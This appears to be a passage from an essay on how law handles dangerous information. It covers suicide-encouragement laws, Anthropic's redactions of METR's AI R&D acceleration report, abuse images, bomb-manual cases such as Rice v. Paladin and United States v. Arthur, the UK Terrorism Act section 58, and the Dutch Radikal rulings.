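The law mostly separates assistance from discussion. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal woman and urged people he met in chat rooms to kill themselves. In his 2014 appeal, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on "encouraging" or "advising" suicide as a violation of free speech. It upheld the ban on "assisting", which can include giving someone instructions. A lower court then convicted him of assisting one man's death.

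In England and Wales, a person commits a crime by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide if they intend that effect. The offence covers material on websites, even if the writer doesn't know who will read it. The Online Safety Act 2023 also requires platforms to keep children away from instructions for suicide, even where adults may lawfully read them. In April 2025, the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into a suicide forum, its first into a single service under the Act. The forum began blocking British visitors that July, but people elsewhere could still visit it.

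Australia shows that such a law can be too broad. Since 2006, it has banned using phones or the Internet to promote or teach a suicide method with the intention that someone use it. Several states later legalised voluntary assisted dying. In 2023, a federal court ruled that assisted dying counts as suicide under the ban, so doctors risked prosecution if they gave certain advice to eligible patients by phone or video. This probably most affected seriously ill people who lived far from a doctor.

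### AI research that could help rivals

In 2026, Anthropic let the evaluator METR examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

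The public can't see most of the reasons for this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

This could be a trade secret, dangerous information or both. To apply the test used earlier for a declassified weapon design, suppose Anthropic no longer cared about its competitive position. Someone who thinks faster AI progress leaves too little time to make AI safe would still have a reason to want the results unpublished. By that reasoning, some of the evidence could be dangerous information.

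But the danger is indirect. Another developer would have to use the results to build more capable models sooner, and those models would have to cause harm that a slower pace would have prevented. The same results could also help people build useful models. Anthropic uses its methods every day, so it can hardly think using them is always wrong. It seems to think the world is safer if fewer companies have them, which is also best for its business.

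Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, challenged that reasoning. On 27 November, he asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. She called the information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

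Byrne proposes limited circulation, which would suit information that is dangerous mainly if other AI companies get it, since a parliamentary committee does not train models. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, as the earlier example of 50 people with a document suggests, but it could let a few members read the report in a secure room. If it refused even that, the commercial explanation would seem more likely.

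METR's arrangement with Anthropic limits some of the damage from secrecy. METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These safeguards matter because the hidden evidence bears on public safety. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

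### Abuse images and propaganda

Müller includes "some" corrupting information in his category of dangerous information. He notes that most countries ban sexual images of children partly for the sake of the real victims and partly because the images might encourage viewers to abuse more children. Only the second reason resembles his argument about weapons, but the effect on viewers is probably too hard to prove to meet his own standard for censorship.

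The first reason applies whatever viewers do next. Someone abused a child to make the picture, and each new viewer intrudes on that child again. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban such pictures largely because of the harm to the children in them. In 2002, it struck down a federal ban on realistic images made without any real child.

Publishing abuse images is therefore more like violating someone's privacy, though much graver, than like publishing a weapon design. The images don't fit Müller's consent test neatly, because an adult survivor's permission wouldn't make it acceptable to publish pictures of her abuse as a child. But she has a claim over them that nobody has over a bomb design. A text that teaches people how to abuse children is a better example of dangerous information, because its danger lies in what readers could do. Possessing such a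 text has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015.

Müller excludes all political opinion, but propaganda can lead to killing. The man who murdered ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 wrote that a clip of the Christchurch video had started him toward the attack. Müller could reply that most people who saw the clip were horrified, and that a government with the power to ban persuasive opinions would soon use it for other purposes.

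In January 2026, an American federal appeals court drew the line in nearly the same place. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ali Al-Timimi, co-founder of an Islamic centre in Virginia, urged followers to join the mujahideen and get combat training in Pakistan. A jury convicted him in 2005 of several crimes, including soliciting others to wage war against the United States. The appeals court overturned the convictions because it found that he had not urged a concrete criminal plan or given practical help with any particular crime (Fourth Circuit, 2026).

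### American laws that depend on intent

A month earlier, the same court, the Fourth Circuit, had upheld Christopher Arthur's conviction for teaching about explosives in *United States v. Arthur* (2025). Arthur had sold manuals online about fighting off a military force. After a fatal incident in 2020 involving one of his customers, the FBI found 14 live pipe bombs in the customer's home, identical to those in Arthur's manuals. The FBI then sent an informant, who told Arthur that federal agents were likely to return to the informant's house and he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to defend the house with explosives.

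One rule in Section 842(p) depends on what the speaker *intends*, and the other on whether the speaker *knows* that the recipient plans a violent crime. Prosecutors used the knowledge rule against Arthur for the lesson but not for the manuals, even though a customer had apparently built bombs from them.

The court's reasoning suggests why. In its example, someone sends a book on bomb-making to ten people, and one of them later says he will use it for a violent crime. The sender has committed no offence under the knowledge rule, because he didn't know about the plan when he sent the book. The judges thought the intent rule suited information published to the world more naturally.

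The court also argued that without the lesson, the pupil would have lacked the means to commit the crime. That is doubtful as a general claim, since many manuals are in print. The law is easier to defend on the ground that nobody should knowingly help a would-be killer, even if he could have found help elsewhere. One of the three judges dissented, worried that the decision could discourage lawful speech, according to Daley (2025), in *4th Circ. Upholds 25-Year Sentence For Bomb Instruction*.

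Intent is hard to prove. Prosecutors charged Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist, under the intent rule after he told an audience in San Diego how he had made a firebomb. Judge Miller let the case go ahead (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment*), but the jury could not agree on a verdict. Coronado later pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors.

#### Rice v. Paladin

The best-known American case about a dangerous book concerned a manual for contract killers. In 1993, James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The woman's former husband had hired him. Perry had bought the manual by mail order and followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin.

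In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment did not prevent the lawsuit. The court treated the manual as practical help with a crime rather than abstract advocacy. But it accepted that free speech may protect a publisher who merely knows, or could foresee, that some readers will misuse a book. Without that protection, anyone who publishes for a large audience would have to worry about being sued over one reader's misuse.

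Paladin had made the decision much easier by agreeing, for the purposes of the case, that it had intended criminals to use the manual for murder. It did so to get a ruling on the constitutional question, and few publishers would concede that again. The judges thought a jury could have found that intent even without the concession, but no jury considered it. According to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, an article for independent publishers, Paladin's insurer decided not to risk a trial. The company settled and withdrew the book.

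Holland feared that a weaker test would replace intent for material on the Internet. Anyone can read a web page anonymously and immediately, and he thought courts might treat those ordinary features as proof that instructions are dangerous. Almost any disfavoured page of instructions would then be at risk. The ruling against Arthur is narrower, since it still requires knowledge about a recipient.

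### A British law that depends on content

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019, it has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person wanted to help a terrorist, but a reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act lists journalism and academic research as examples.

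In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited section 58 to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, such as a bomb manual. Read literally, the section might also cover a train timetable. The court also required that the information offer practical help, so propaganda alone doesn't count. One defendant, G, was a prisoner with schizophrenia who had collected material about explosives, he said, to annoy the prison staff. The judges held that this was not a reasonable excuse, even if he never meant to use the material.

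Innocent people can also be arrested and held under the law before they get to explain themselves. In 2008, police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a student at the University of Nottingham, under the Terrorism Act. He had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual from a US government website for his research on terrorism. Police held him for nearly a week before releasing him without charge, and he later received a £20,000 settlement.

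A law against dangerous information covers too few people if it is based on intent and too many if it is based on content. Suppose 1,000 people post the same bomb manual and only five want to help attackers. A law based on intent reaches at most those five, but an attacker can use any of the other 995 copies. Now suppose 10,000 people download the manual and ten are planning attacks. A law based on content lets police arrest all ten before they act, but it also makes suspects of the other 9,990. Some of them will have no better excuse than curiosity, and some researchers may decide not to look at the manual at all.

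### The Radikal rulings

The Dutch courts took a different approach in the cases over *Radikal*'s articles on railway sabotage. A host becomes responsible if it knows that a page is plainly unlawful and leaves it up. In April 2002, an Amsterdam court ordered the provider XS4ALL to take the articles down, and an appeals court agreed that November. XS4ALL had not written the articles and didn't need to share *Radikal*'s aims to be responsible.

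In June 2002, the court ordered Indymedia, a network of activist news sites, to remove links that led directly or indirectly to copies of the articles. In Bostrom's terms, the court treated the links as an attention hazard. In 1997, a Berlin court had acquitted the politician Angela Marquardt, who was prosecuted over a link to *Radikal* on her website. She had put up the link before the issue in question appeared.

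Responsibility for links needs some limit of this kind, because a page can change after someone links to it. Such responsibility could also affect a journalist who links to a document to show that it exists. Copies can appear faster than courts can deal with them. When German providers blocked access to XS4ALL over *Radikal* in 1996, supporters copied the magazine to dozens of other sites.

The approach doesn't require proof of what a host intended, and it doesn't target ordinary readers. But it doesn't address private copies, and it works only if somebody finds the page and complains. *Radikal*'s instructions threatened a railway company, which had lawyers and an obvious reason to sue. The people a published virus might kill don't know that they would be among its victims, so a public authority would have to act for them.
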